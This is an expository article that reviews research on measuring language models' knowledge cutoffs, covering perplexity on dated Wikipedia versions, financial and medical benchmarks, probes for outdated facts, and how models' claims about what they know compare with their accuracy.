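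*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on financial facts. Its 9,000 multiple-choice questions, half in Chinese and half in English, cover January 2023 to September 2026. In the main test, models must choose one of four options, so they can't refuse. To allow for gradual decline, the method fits each model's monthly accuracy with a high plateau, a sloping section and a low plateau, and takes the first month of the low plateau as the boundary. The researchers repeated this procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much the boundary depends on which questions are used.

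| Model | Released | Reported cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
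| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |

The boundary is the month in which accuracy has reached its low level, so a model whose knowledge ended on 30 April would ideally have a boundary in May. GPT-6 Astra's boundary is one month later than that. The gap is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose knowledge of financial facts appears to extend up to three months past OpenAI's date. However, the resampled dates reach back to March, and a March boundary would fit OpenAI's date. If the later boundary is right, Sol is a newer example of the problem Paleka and colleagues warned about, in which a model has more recent knowledge than its reported cutoff implies.

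For Haiku 4.5, the measured boundary matches Anthropic's reliable-knowledge date of February 2025, not its training-data date of July. This match is fragile because accuracy was only 37.0% in January 2025, against 25% for random guessing, and fewer than half of the resamples placed the boundary in February.

Li and colleagues also checked whether later questions were harder. Four older Qwen2.5 models stayed close to 25% throughout, while the five newer models in the comparison declined by more. This is good evidence that the later questions had not just become harder to guess. It can't show whether they concerned more obscure facts, because the older models were already guessing and would score about 25% either way.

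The boundary also depends on the kind of financial information. For Haiku 5.5, it is March 2026 for market-wide movements, June for industry news, and August for economic data and policy.

Neither this benchmark nor the news leaderboard records what the 2026 models state as their cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* found no model that stated a cutoff later than its developer's date, but in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5 gave October 2024 when asked directly, a month after the date OpenAI reports. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B again matched their developers' dates. But GPT-4o's knowledge of the financial facts in that study ended in the first quarter of 2023, at least six months before its scores fell on the news questions.

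## Likelihood tests on dated versions of documents

A model's answers to news questions depend on its tendency to answer as well as its knowledge. Likelihood tests avoid this problem by measuring the probability the model assigns to each word of an existing text, given the words before it. A tester can compare a 2019 version and a 2023 version of the same text to see which one the model gives a higher probability.

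*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced a likelihood test on dated versions of documents and the term "effective cutoff". A model's effective cutoff for a given source is the date of the version that matches the model most closely, so a plainer name would be the "best-matching month". The paper's code page describes it as the time when the model's knowledge is "most concentrated". It can differ by years from the last date the model knows about, which news questions measure. The paper gives the example of someone who asks a model for tax advice and trusts its reported cutoff of 2023, although the model's knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

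### Finding the best-matching month

Cheng and colleagues built two sets of dated text. The first contains 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, each downloaded as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023, which gives 85 versions per article. News accumulates new articles while old ones mostly stay the same, so for the second set they collected 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. The news set ends in July 2020 because Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplied the articles, had removed the newspaper from its recent crawls over copyright concerns.

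They then measured each text's perplexity, which is lower the less a text surprises the model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁) )

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

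To illustrate the calculation, suppose an article about the invented town of Larkford consists of one sentence, "Larkford's mayor is Ruiz", and editors update the name whenever the mayor changes. Each word is one token, and the model gives each of the first three words a probability of 0.5.

| Version | Last word | Probability of last word | Probability of sentence | Perplexity | Relative perplexity |
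|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ruiz | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2021 | Cole | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 2.99 | 0.40 |
| 2023 | Shah | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 4.47 | 1 |

The 2019 version has the lowest perplexity, so 2019 is the model's effective cutoff for this article. The last column rescales the perplexities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Cheng and colleagues do the same with their monthly averages, which lets them draw curves for different models on one graph. Rescaling doesn't change which month is lowest.

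The real test uses the first 512 tokens of each Wikipedia article and the first 256 of each news article. A Wikipedia page can turn into a redirect for a month, which makes its perplexity jump, so the test drops the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month before averaging. According to the paper, the low point of a curve isn't always sharp, and the result is better understood as a spread of dates.

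The method needs little text. For three models, the best-matching month stayed the same when the researchers used only 100 articles, and the curves became unreliable only at 50. Model size also made little difference. The curves for five sizes of Pythia and three sizes of Meta's original LLaMA each reached their lowest point in the expected month.

### Sharp for some models, years early for others

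The main results cover eight models whose training data is public or at least described. The table leaves out Falcon, whose curve resembles that of its sister model FalconRW. Any specific months in the table for the last three models come from van Adrichem and colleagues, who later read them off the published graphs.

| Model | Wikipedia copy in the training data | End of web crawl data | Best-matching month for Wikipedia |
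|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | 2020 | between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | January 2023 | June 2019 |
| FalconRW | none | February 2023 | January 2020 |
| OLMo | March 2023 | June 2023 | February or March 2020 |

Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained only on the Pile, a public collection of texts that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity on Wikipedia articles dips for versions from exactly that month. Their perplexity on New York Times articles begins to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's crawl data ends. So the method can find the right date, at least for models with fairly simple training data.

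The other models best match much older versions of Wikipedia than their developers supplied. RedPajama's training data includes a full copy from March 2023, but the model best matches the articles as they stood 45 months earlier. For OLMo, the difference is about three years. FalconRW's developers excluded everything on wikipedia.org so that they could add a clean copy to other models later. The model still assigns the highest likelihood to Wikipedia articles as they stood around January 2020, so its training data must have included copies from other sites.

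The news test covered only models whose crawl data ends before 2021, so the study can't show whether a model like RedPajama has fresh knowledge of news alongside stale knowledge of Wikipedia. There is good reason to expect this, because a news article from 2023 adds to those from 2019, while a 2023 version of a Wikipedia article contradicts or replaces parts of the 2019 version. If the model has seen the old version more often, it may still favor that version.

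### Where the old versions come from

To find out what the models had been trained on, Cheng and colleagues searched almost four trillion tokens of public training data. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and compared them with all of the article's 85 monthly versions. They counted a document as a copy if changing less than a fifth of its characters would turn it into one of those versions, and assigned it to the month of the closest version.

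In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the copies came from before 2023, even though the data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March of that year. The model's perplexity was lowest around mid-2019, close to the dates of most of these older copies. The search returned only ten documents per article, so it would have undercounted the copies of any article that had more than ten.

Developers try to remove repeated text, a step called deduplication, but their filters miss a lot. Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty in FalconRW's data that differed only in their footnote numbers. C4's developers meant to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage in the dataset, a cleaned version of a single web crawl, but it still contains two biographies of Natalie Portman that differ only in their spacing. RedPajama's crawl data has ten exact copies of the article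 on Adam Sandler. The copies in a model's data can also be of different ages, and each one strengthens the model's knowledge of the version it contains.

Repetition can also help developers. The Pile's creators deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia, which seems to be why the models trained on it match March 2020 so sharply. Another version of Pythia was trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies. For that model, the sharp dip disappears and the best-matching month moves earlier, towards the old versions of Wikipedia in the crawl data. This comparison is stronger evidence for the effect of repetition than the RedPajama counts, because the two versions of Pythia differ mainly in how often the text was repeated.

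Stricter filtering of near-duplicates might make matters worse. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a training set from 114 monthly crawls and removed near-duplicates only within each month. They reasoned that a filter comparing new months with old ones could discard an updated page in which only a few key facts had changed, so the model would learn only the old facts.

Deduplication matters more because new crawls don't contain mostly new text. Common Crawl publishes a crawl of two to three billion web addresses roughly every month, and the Pile, C4 and RedPajama all draw on it. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) describes these crawls as a stable core that the crawler fetches every time and a shell of sites that come and go. A developer who combines twenty crawls may collect twenty copies of a core page that nobody has edited since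 2016. Paris and colleagues studied which sites recur, but not how old their text is.

The age of the text is hard to measure because most web pages carry no reliable date. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the ages of pages at a million random addresses from C4, using the date of each address's first copy in the Internet Archive. By this estimate, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and a non-trivial amount of text was ten to twenty years old when Common Crawl collected it in April 2019. The 2011 to 2019 range is wide, so the 92% figure alone doesn't show that most of the pages were stale. The estimated dates could also be wrong in either direction, because an old address may hold new text and the Internet Archive sometimes finds a page months after its creation.

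In *TiC-LM*, Li and colleagues trained models on one monthly crawl after another, from May 2013 to July 2024, and tested how well they predicted names in Wikipedia passages from different months. The models often did best on a given month's passages only after training on crawls from several years later, so later crawls evidently still taught them older facts. Part of the improvement may be due to more training, which makes a model better at predicting text in general.

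### The 2026 retest

Van Adrichem and colleagues used the perplexity method as a comparison for their own estimate based on verb tense. For eight pretrained models they took the dates from the graphs in *Dated Data*, and for five newer ones they ran the published code themselves. All five have a training cutoff of December 2023:

| Model | Best-matching month | Months before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
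| Llama 3.2 1B | November 2020 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | May 2019 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 | 55 |
| OLMo 2 1B | October 2018 | 62 |
| OLMo 2 7B | September 2018 | 63 |

Across all 13 models, the method missed the training cutoff by an average of 2.71 years. The five models trained on the Pile or its deduplicated version are each listed as six months off, while the other eight are off by an average of 49 months, or just over four years.

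The six-month gap comes mostly from the choice of reference date. Van Adrichem and colleagues count from September 2020, which they give as the end of the Pile's data, but the Pile's copy of Wikipedia is from March 2020, the same date the method returned. However, three of these five models are deduplicated versions of Pythia, and the retest appears to assign them the date of ordinary Pythia. Cheng and colleagues found an earlier date for the deduplicated version, so the true gap for those three is probably larger.

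The other figures have smaller problems. The two papers disagree on when the RedPajama and OLMo data end, by at most five months. The original set of Wikipedia versions stops in April 2023, so if van Adrichem and colleagues kept that range, the latest date the method could give is eight months before December 2023. Both problems are far too small to explain gaps of three to five years. The 18-month difference between the results for the two Llama 3.2 models is another reason not to read too much into a single month. If several years of Wikipedia fit a model almost equally well, a tiny difference in perplexity determines which month has the lowest value.

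### A stale match alongside newer knowledge

Cheng and colleagues designed the method to find the version of a source that a model has absorbed best. They expected this version to be older than the cutoff for models trained on many web crawls, and their explanation predicts the large gaps in the retest. The method clearly fails to show when training data ends for most recent models.

A model can assign the highest likelihood to an old version of a document and still be able to produce the newer facts. In the Larkford example, the model gives "Ruiz" a probability of 0.5 and "Shah" only 0.02, but it might give "Shah" 0.8 if the sentence began "In 2023, Larkford's mayor was". The original sentence doesn't indicate a year, so the model favors the name that appeared most often in its training data.

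Llama 3.1 8B seems to be a real example. Its best-matching month for Wikipedia is May 2019, but in the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, its scores did not drop until March 2023. The two studies probably used different versions of the model, one before post-training and one after. But post-training is unlikely to have added almost four years of news, so the difference must come mostly from what the two tests measure.

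Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 2 also matches Wikipedia from well before its cutoff, and its responses to questions whose answers change over time best fit 2019. Zhao and colleagues could shift those responses to earlier or later years. After they trained the model on answers from 2010, its score for that year rose to 2.8 times its original level. The weights apparently hold several versions of the same facts, and the researchers could align the model most easily to 2019.

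Van Adrichem and colleagues had the pretrained OLMo 2 models complete sentences about the latest holder of a title or office, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. Only 4% of the completions were correct as of the 2023 cutoff, while 81% named an earlier holder and the rest were invented. Low perplexity on old articles therefore goes together with outdated answers, at least when the prompt gives no date.

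The month with the lowest perplexity is an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge, because some versions of an article are easier to predict whatever the model knows, for instance after editors have tidied the opening paragraph. In *TiC-LM*, Li and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the score of a reference model trained on all the months, and for Wikipedia they counted only the tokens in names. *Dated Data* makes neither correction. Ease of prediction can't fully explain where the low points fall, because different models have them in different months on identical texts, but it could shift the lowest month when a curve is nearly flat.

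The choice of articles may also affect the estimated cutoff. Heavily edited pages tend to cover popular subjects, which other websites are probably more likely to copy. An obscure article might have fewer old copies and a later best-matching month. The effective cutoff may therefore vary between subjects within Wikipedia, as well as between sources.

### Only with access to probabilities

The test requires the model's probability for every token of a text the researcher supplies. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can calculate these probabilities, even if the training data is secret, but researchers can't run the test on a model if the company's service returns only finished answers. Cheng and colleagues ran it on Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. Gemma matched Wikipedia from about 2021, much later than the other two, which they took as a sign that Google had succeeded in aligning it to a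 more recent version. Nobody outside Google can check this explanation without the training data. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that they could verify their findings for OLMo but not for closed models.

Cheng and colleagues compared perplexity with cutoff dates from documentation and didn't ask the models about themselves. A gap of four years therefore isn't evidence that a model misdescribes its own knowledge, although Ai2 presents the result as a mismatch between the training cutoff a model gives when asked and what it knows.

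In the news study, Llama 3.1 8B stated its knowledge cutoff as December 2023, the same date Meta gives. The knowledge it uses by default for many changing facts may be more than four years older.

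## Tests of outdated knowledge in medicine, software and changing facts

Outdated knowledge is most likely to mislead when a task needs current facts but nobody mentions a date. Pęzik and colleagues found such a case when testing Llama 3.1 70B. They asked whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need intervention. The model answered from older, less protective US workplace standards, without warning that its knowledge might be out of date. The researchers note that 15 micrograms is now the European Union's limit, under rules they date to February 2024.

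This example is weaker than it looks, because Llama could have learned about the proposal to lower the limits but not about the final law. Meta reports a cutoff of December 2023 for the model, and the news test puts the end of its knowledge in September or October of that year. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023), on a page it has since updated, dates the proposal to February 2023 and the votes that approved it to February 2024.

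The new limit was not in force when the researchers published their result in late 2025. The directive, on EUR-Lex, sets the limit at 15 micrograms but allows 30 until the end of 2028. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Limits down for on-the-job lead exposure* (2026), the binding limit fell from 70 to 30 only in April 2026. A worker at 15 was therefore far below the European limit at the time, and a European directive doesn't make a US standard out of date. The remaining fault is that the model didn't indicate that exposure limits change.

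A model can give an outdated answer for three reasons. It may never have learned the newer fact, it may have learned it but still give the older one by default, or it may fail to treat the question as time-dependent. The first doesn't contradict the model's stated cutoff, because the model is using the latest knowledge it has. Only the other two can create a gap between the stated cutoff and the recency of the knowledge used. A model that defaults to an older fact is answering from well before its stated cutoff, and a model that fails to treat the question as time-dependent may state its cutoff correctly when asked but still present old information as current.

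### Revised medical guidance

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025) tests whether models know about revised advice on treating COVID-19. Its 363 multiple-choice questions cover recommendations that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guidelines. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose cutoffs all fall after June 2023, scored over 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, which have earlier cutoffs, did significantly worse. The study attributes the difference to the recency of the training data.

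The newer models are also better in other ways. Llama 3.3 70B has more than five times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B, and Meta released it almost a year and a half later, with improved training. It would probably do better on a medical exam even if both models' data ended on the same day. It may also be better at working out which option is the revised advice. If the older models did nearly as well as the newer ones on recommendations that stayed the same, recency would be the more likely explanation for their low scores on the changed ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5 reached a similar level despite their difference in ability, which favours recency, although scores above 90% leave little room for a difference to show.

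A larger test covers many more conditions. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, collected successive guidelines from the same medical societies and wrote 721 questions about what had changed. Each question offers the current recommendation, the older one, two wrong but plausible options and "I don't know". The last column of this selection from their results leaves out all other answers and gives the current recommendation's share of the rest:

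| Model | Current | Older | "I don't know" | Current as a share of current and older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.5% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 36.7% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 0.5% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% | 68% |

GPT-4o has the lowest accuracy in this table, mostly because it often declined to answer. When it chose between the two guidelines, it picked the current one at least as often as GPT-5 did. Accuracy alone would therefore make GPT-4o's knowledge look older than it is.

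The current guidelines in the test date from 2008 to 2026, and some are newer than the models, so the test can't fully separate guidelines a model never learned from ones it learned but didn't use. Accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines got more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which could explain the decline before the cutoff. A model can't have learned a guideline published after its training, so correct answers about those guidelines must come from guessing or from earlier research that supported the same recommendations.

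These questions name the year of the guideline, which gives the model a clue that the date matters. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used questions without dates, which is closer to how people usually ask. It drew on reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence and updates its conclusions as new trials appear. For 512 questions, such as whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, a later review had changed the verdict. Eight models classified each claim as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". They gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers, although most of the newer verdicts date from before 2023.

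Those percentages are weak evidence of outdated knowledge, because a model choosing at random among the three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time. "Not enough information" was the outdated verdict for 237 questions but the latest one for only 160, so a model that always gave this answer would match the outdated verdict 46% of the time without knowing anything about medicine. A model that always answered "supported" would match the latest verdict in 43% of cases and the outdated one in 30%.

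Vladika and colleagues read many of the models' explanations and found that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. They also searched OLMo 2's public training data for the titles of the reviews and found that the titles of older reviews appear more often. This fits the argument that text about a subject accumulates over the years, though they didn't test whether the most frequently mentioned reviews were the ones that misled the model.

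Giving a model the new guideline doesn't fully solve the problem. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, supplied 14 models with the updated text for 1,709 revised recommendations. One small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. Even for the strongest model, the gap was 20 percentage points. Instructing Qwen3-4B to prioritise the revised evidence reduced the outdated content it kept, but did not significantly increase full incorporation. Missing knowledge can't be the cause, because the models were given the new text and often acknowledged the revision. But a response can also fall short by omitting part of the revision, so the gap doesn't measure only how often models keep outdated advice.

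### Older facts that win by default

Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models can hold newer facts without using them. They found that Llama 2's default answers best fit 2019. Without retraining the model, they then changed only the prompt, adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and putting five examples with 2022 answers before it. The largest Llama 2 model's score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers for 2022, rose from 17.2 to 27.4 out of 100, almost as high as the 27.9 it reached after retraining.

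A prompt can't add facts to the weights, so Llama 2 must already have held much of the knowledge behind this improvement. The five examples may also have helped with the format of the answers. But when the researchers targeted 2021 instead, the model did better on 2021 answers than on 2022 ones, so the date in the prompt evidently affected which version of a fact it gave. Most of the 2022 answers were still wrong with either method, in many cases probably because the model had never learned the newer fact.

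Post-training can also unintentionally shift the year that a model's answers reflect by default. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a sample of Natural Questions, a widely used set of questions and answers, the model's answers moved towards 2017. They suspect this is because the set's creators drew on information from around that time. A developer who reuses an old dataset to teach a model how to answer may therefore also shift its answers towards the period when the dataset was made.

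Later studies offer some evidence against the idea that models usually give the older fact. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in their medical questions to that of the older guideline, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current guidelines. The models often gave the newer advice even when the question called for the older. Newer recommendations may seem more plausible to a model trained on a lot of medical text, whereas nothing makes one football coach a more plausible answer than another.

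The researchers also asked five models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that had the dates right would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and three smaller models in none. This standard is strict, because each case takes 54 yes-or-no answers and a few stray ones could break the pattern. Still, these models seem to have learned many medical recommendations without reliably learning when each one applied.

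The same problem is easier to check in software. In April 2023, version 2.0 of pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, removed a method called `append` that many tutorials had taught for adding rows. A programmer may ask how to add a row without mentioning a date or version, but the right answer depends on which version is installed. The training data of a model trained on data up to 2024 probably includes both the old method and its replacement, and the model may write the old one because it appears more often. Repeating the request with "in pandas 2.0" added would show whether the model had learned the replacement. Running the code would reveal the mistake immediately, whereas an outdated exposure limit looks just like a current one.

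### Differences between subjects

How much a model remembers depends heavily on the subject. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked models who held a position, or which team an athlete played for, during a stated period. The models correctly answered about 80% of questions about heads of state, 56% about companies, 43% about athletes and 26% about other organisations. The researchers suggest that public sources contain much less dated information on company appointments and club transfers than on heads of state.

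These figures measure accuracy across many years, so they don't show when a model's knowledge of each subject ends. But weaker recall can make the measured cutoff earlier. Suppose a model normally recalls 80% of facts about heads of state and 26% about organisations, and both rates halve every six months as its training data thins out. If the effective cutoff is the point at which recall falls to 10%, the model reaches it after 18 months for heads of state and about 8 months for organisations. The two cutoffs would be almost ten months apart, even though coverage of both subjects thinned from the same day at the same rate.

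Real cutoffs seem to differ by subject. GPT-4o's knowledge of financial facts ended earlier than its knowledge of news, although differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap. Even so, a single self-reported cutoff can't be right for both subjects. A user who asks about a company's chair may get an older answer than one who asks about a president, and neither can tell this from the cutoff the model states.

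### Detecting outdated answers inside a model

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of outdated knowledge in a model's internal calculations. They used dated records from Wikidata, a public database, to write 3,511 questions about who governs, coaches, chairs or owns something in a given year. They asked six models these questions, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The largest model has nine billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use.

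The records let the researchers sort wrong answers about facts that had changed since the cutoff. Llama 2 provides an example of each kind:

| Answer | Question | Llama 2's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already outdated at the cutoff | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Correct at the cutoff but outdated since | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
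| Matches nobody in the records | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

Only the Pennsylvania answer is what a model with perfect knowledge up to its cutoff would give. The PSG answer, which the researchers call stale recall, was already wrong at the cutoff. Across the six models, 454 answers named someone who had already left by the cutoff, and 396 named the person who held the position then. More than half of these outdated answers therefore can't be explained by the cutoff. In those cases, the model may have missed the last change before its cutoff, or learned about it and still produced the earlier name.

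Another 2,139 answers matched no one in the records. The researchers treat these as invented names, but some may be correct names that the database lacks or spells differently.

Their detector is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's hidden state, which is the list of numbers it computes at a given layer as it processes a token. The probe reads the hidden state at the first meaningful token of the answer and calculates

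score = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** is the weights the probe learns, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff, then tested it on facts it had not seen. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have done well just by picking out the later years.

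They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe reached 0.80 to 0.93, while methods that look for uncertainty or errors averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Those low averages make sense because a model can be very confident about an outdated fact. On average, 31% of the stale-recall answers were more confident than the typical correct answer.

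The probe can't be reading knowledge of events after the cutoff, because the model has none. It could be picking up how often a fact tends to change. The researchers tested this with a formula that uses only the number of changes per year before the cutoff, *ρ*, and the years since the cutoff, *t*:

score = 1 − exp(−*ρt*)

For a team that changes its coach every two years, *ρ* is 0.5, so the score two years after the cutoff is 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63. This formula reached an AUROC of 0.71, higher than any method based on uncertainty or errors. The probe reached 0.91 on the same questions, so it uses more than the rate of past changes. It might still use other general patterns, such as the lengths of terms of office.

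Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal depends on what each model knows. They gave two models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score at least 97.5% of the time. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. The two probes could have learned to score the same kinds of question differently, even if the models represented those questions in much the same way.

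A second probe, trained to distinguish stale recall from invented answers, reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Both results show that the hidden states contain information related to outdated knowledge, but not that the models use it when they answer or believe their answers are out of date. Still, checking the 20% of questions that the probe scored highest would catch 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for the formula based on past changes.

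The study offers only indirect evidence on whether models say that their answers may be outdated. One comparison method asks the model how likely its own answer is to be true. Checking the 20% of answers rated least likely to be true caught 32% of the outdated ones, compared with 20% for random checks and 66% for the probe in the same test. The researchers did not measure spontaneous warnings. They limited answers to 25 tokens, and an answer that named a former coach would have counted the same with or without a warning.

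## Paired questions on what a model knows and what it says it knows

A more direct way to compare what a model knows with what it says it knows is to ask about the same dated fact twice, once for the answer and once for whether the model knows it. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues did this with FinDendro, a set of US financial facts, to check the safeguards researchers use in backtests, which score a forecaster on past events. Researchers may try to keep out events whose outcomes the model already knows by asking it which ones it knows and dropping those, or by telling it to answer as of an earlier date.

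### One fact, four prompts

FinDendro has 2,226 facts dated from January 1999 to September 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly values of twelve economic series, such as inflation, unemployment and the oil price. Another 540 are month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 record whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or kept its target interest rate in a given month. The correct answer is always the value published at the time, before any revision.

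The researchers turned each fact into four prompts. They sent each prompt separately, with its options in random order. For the inflation rate in June 2023, which was 3.0%, the prompts work like this:

| Task | Request | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the inflation rate for June 2023 | 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4% |
| 2, recall version | Recall the value from memory | Each value twice, once as known and once as a guess |
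| 2, prediction version | Predict the value | Each value twice, once as already known and once as a prediction |
| 3 | Assume that today is 31 May 2023 and predict the value | The same as in the prediction version |

A model counts as denying that it knows a fact if it picks one of the "I do not know this value" options in the recall version, though it still has to choose a value as its best guess. The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, along with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They ran each prompt once, so they couldn't tell a stable claim from one that would change on a second try.

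### Controls for guessing and rules for the boundaries

Many economic figures barely move from one month to the next, so a model could often be right by repeating the previous month's value. The answer options for a number are spaced about one typical monthly change apart. If the actual change was less than half that distance, the option closest to the previous month's value is also the correct one. The researchers exclude the 47% of numerical facts for which this is true when they measure knowledge, which leaves 1,007.

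Interest rate decisions need a different control, because "unchanged" is correct in 78% of months. The researchers calculate accuracy separately for increases, cuts and unchanged months, then average the three results. A model that always answers "unchanged" therefore scores only a third. With four options for each number and three for each decision, the chance level for the 1,340 controlled facts is

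(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The effective cutoff is the last quarter in which the model's accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold:

*T* = *C* + ½(*B* − *C*)

Here *C* is the chance level of 0.27, and *B* is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. A model with 77% accuracy in those years would have a threshold of 52%. The claim boundary is the last quarter in which the share of facts the model claims to know stays above half its 2015–2020 level. If a model claimed to know 40% of the facts from those years, its claim boundary would be the last quarter in which that share stayed above 20%.

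Both rules compare a model with its own earlier level, so the two boundaries can coincide even if in every period the model denies knowing much of what it knows.

### What GPT-5 denies and still gets right

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly in Task 1. Its effective cutoff is the third quarter of 2024. Qian and colleagues report how often it denied knowing facts before and after that boundary, and how accurate it was on the denied facts. Multiplying out their rounded percentages gives:

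| Date of fact | Facts | Denied | Accuracy on denied facts | Right answers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the effective cutoff | 1,109 | 510 | 75% | 383 | 138 |
| After it | 231 | 231 | 33% | 76 | 62 |
| Total | 1,340 | 741 | 62% | 459 | 200 |

The researchers report 61% accuracy across all denied facts, or about 452 right answers, and rounding can explain the difference. By either figure, GPT-5 got about 250 more right than it would have by blind guessing, nearly all of them on facts from before its cutoff. It claimed to know the other 599 facts and got 95% of them right, or about 569. Adding the 452 brings the total to 1,021, which matches the overall accuracy of 76%.

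These accuracies come from Task 1, whose options include no claims, but GPT-5 also denied knowing a value and gave it correctly in the same answer. It said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and guessed 55.51, which is correct. It did the same for Chevron's price in January 2006 and for the average yen–dollar exchange rate in February 2024.

The researchers compare GPT-5's accuracy of 76% with a claim rate of 38%, but the two figures cover different facts. The 38% is a share of all 2,226 facts, and on the 1,340 controlled ones GPT-5 claimed to know 45%. Accuracy also includes lucky guesses, which a model has no reason to claim as knowledge. If a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest at chance, its accuracy is *k* + 0.27(1 − *k*). An accuracy of 76% then implies that GPT-5 knows about 67%. The same two corrections for all four larger models give:

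| Model | Accuracy | Estimated share known | Share claimed as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% |

When lucky guesses are not counted as knowledge, GPT-5 still claims to know much less than it does, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claim about as much as they know. The researchers' conclusion that most of the frontier models they tested understate their knowledge therefore depends partly on counting lucky guesses.

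A model can be right about how many facts it knows but wrong about which ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 65% of the facts it claimed to know and 48% of those it said it didn't know, while GPT-4o was right on 83% and 34%. Part of each gap exists because models deny knowing almost everything after their cutoff, where their accuracy is low. When the researchers compared only facts from the same period, the gap was 39 percentage points for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama, 18 for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. None of these gaps is likely to be due to chance, so a model's claims are some evidence of which facts it knows.

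Removing the facts a model claims to know may or may not be enough for a backtest. GPT-4o's accuracy on facts it denied knowing was 37% for those from before the cutoff, close to the 32% for those from after it, so this filter removes most of what GPT-4o knows. The same filter would leave many outcomes in a backtest of GPT-5 that the model can already pick out.

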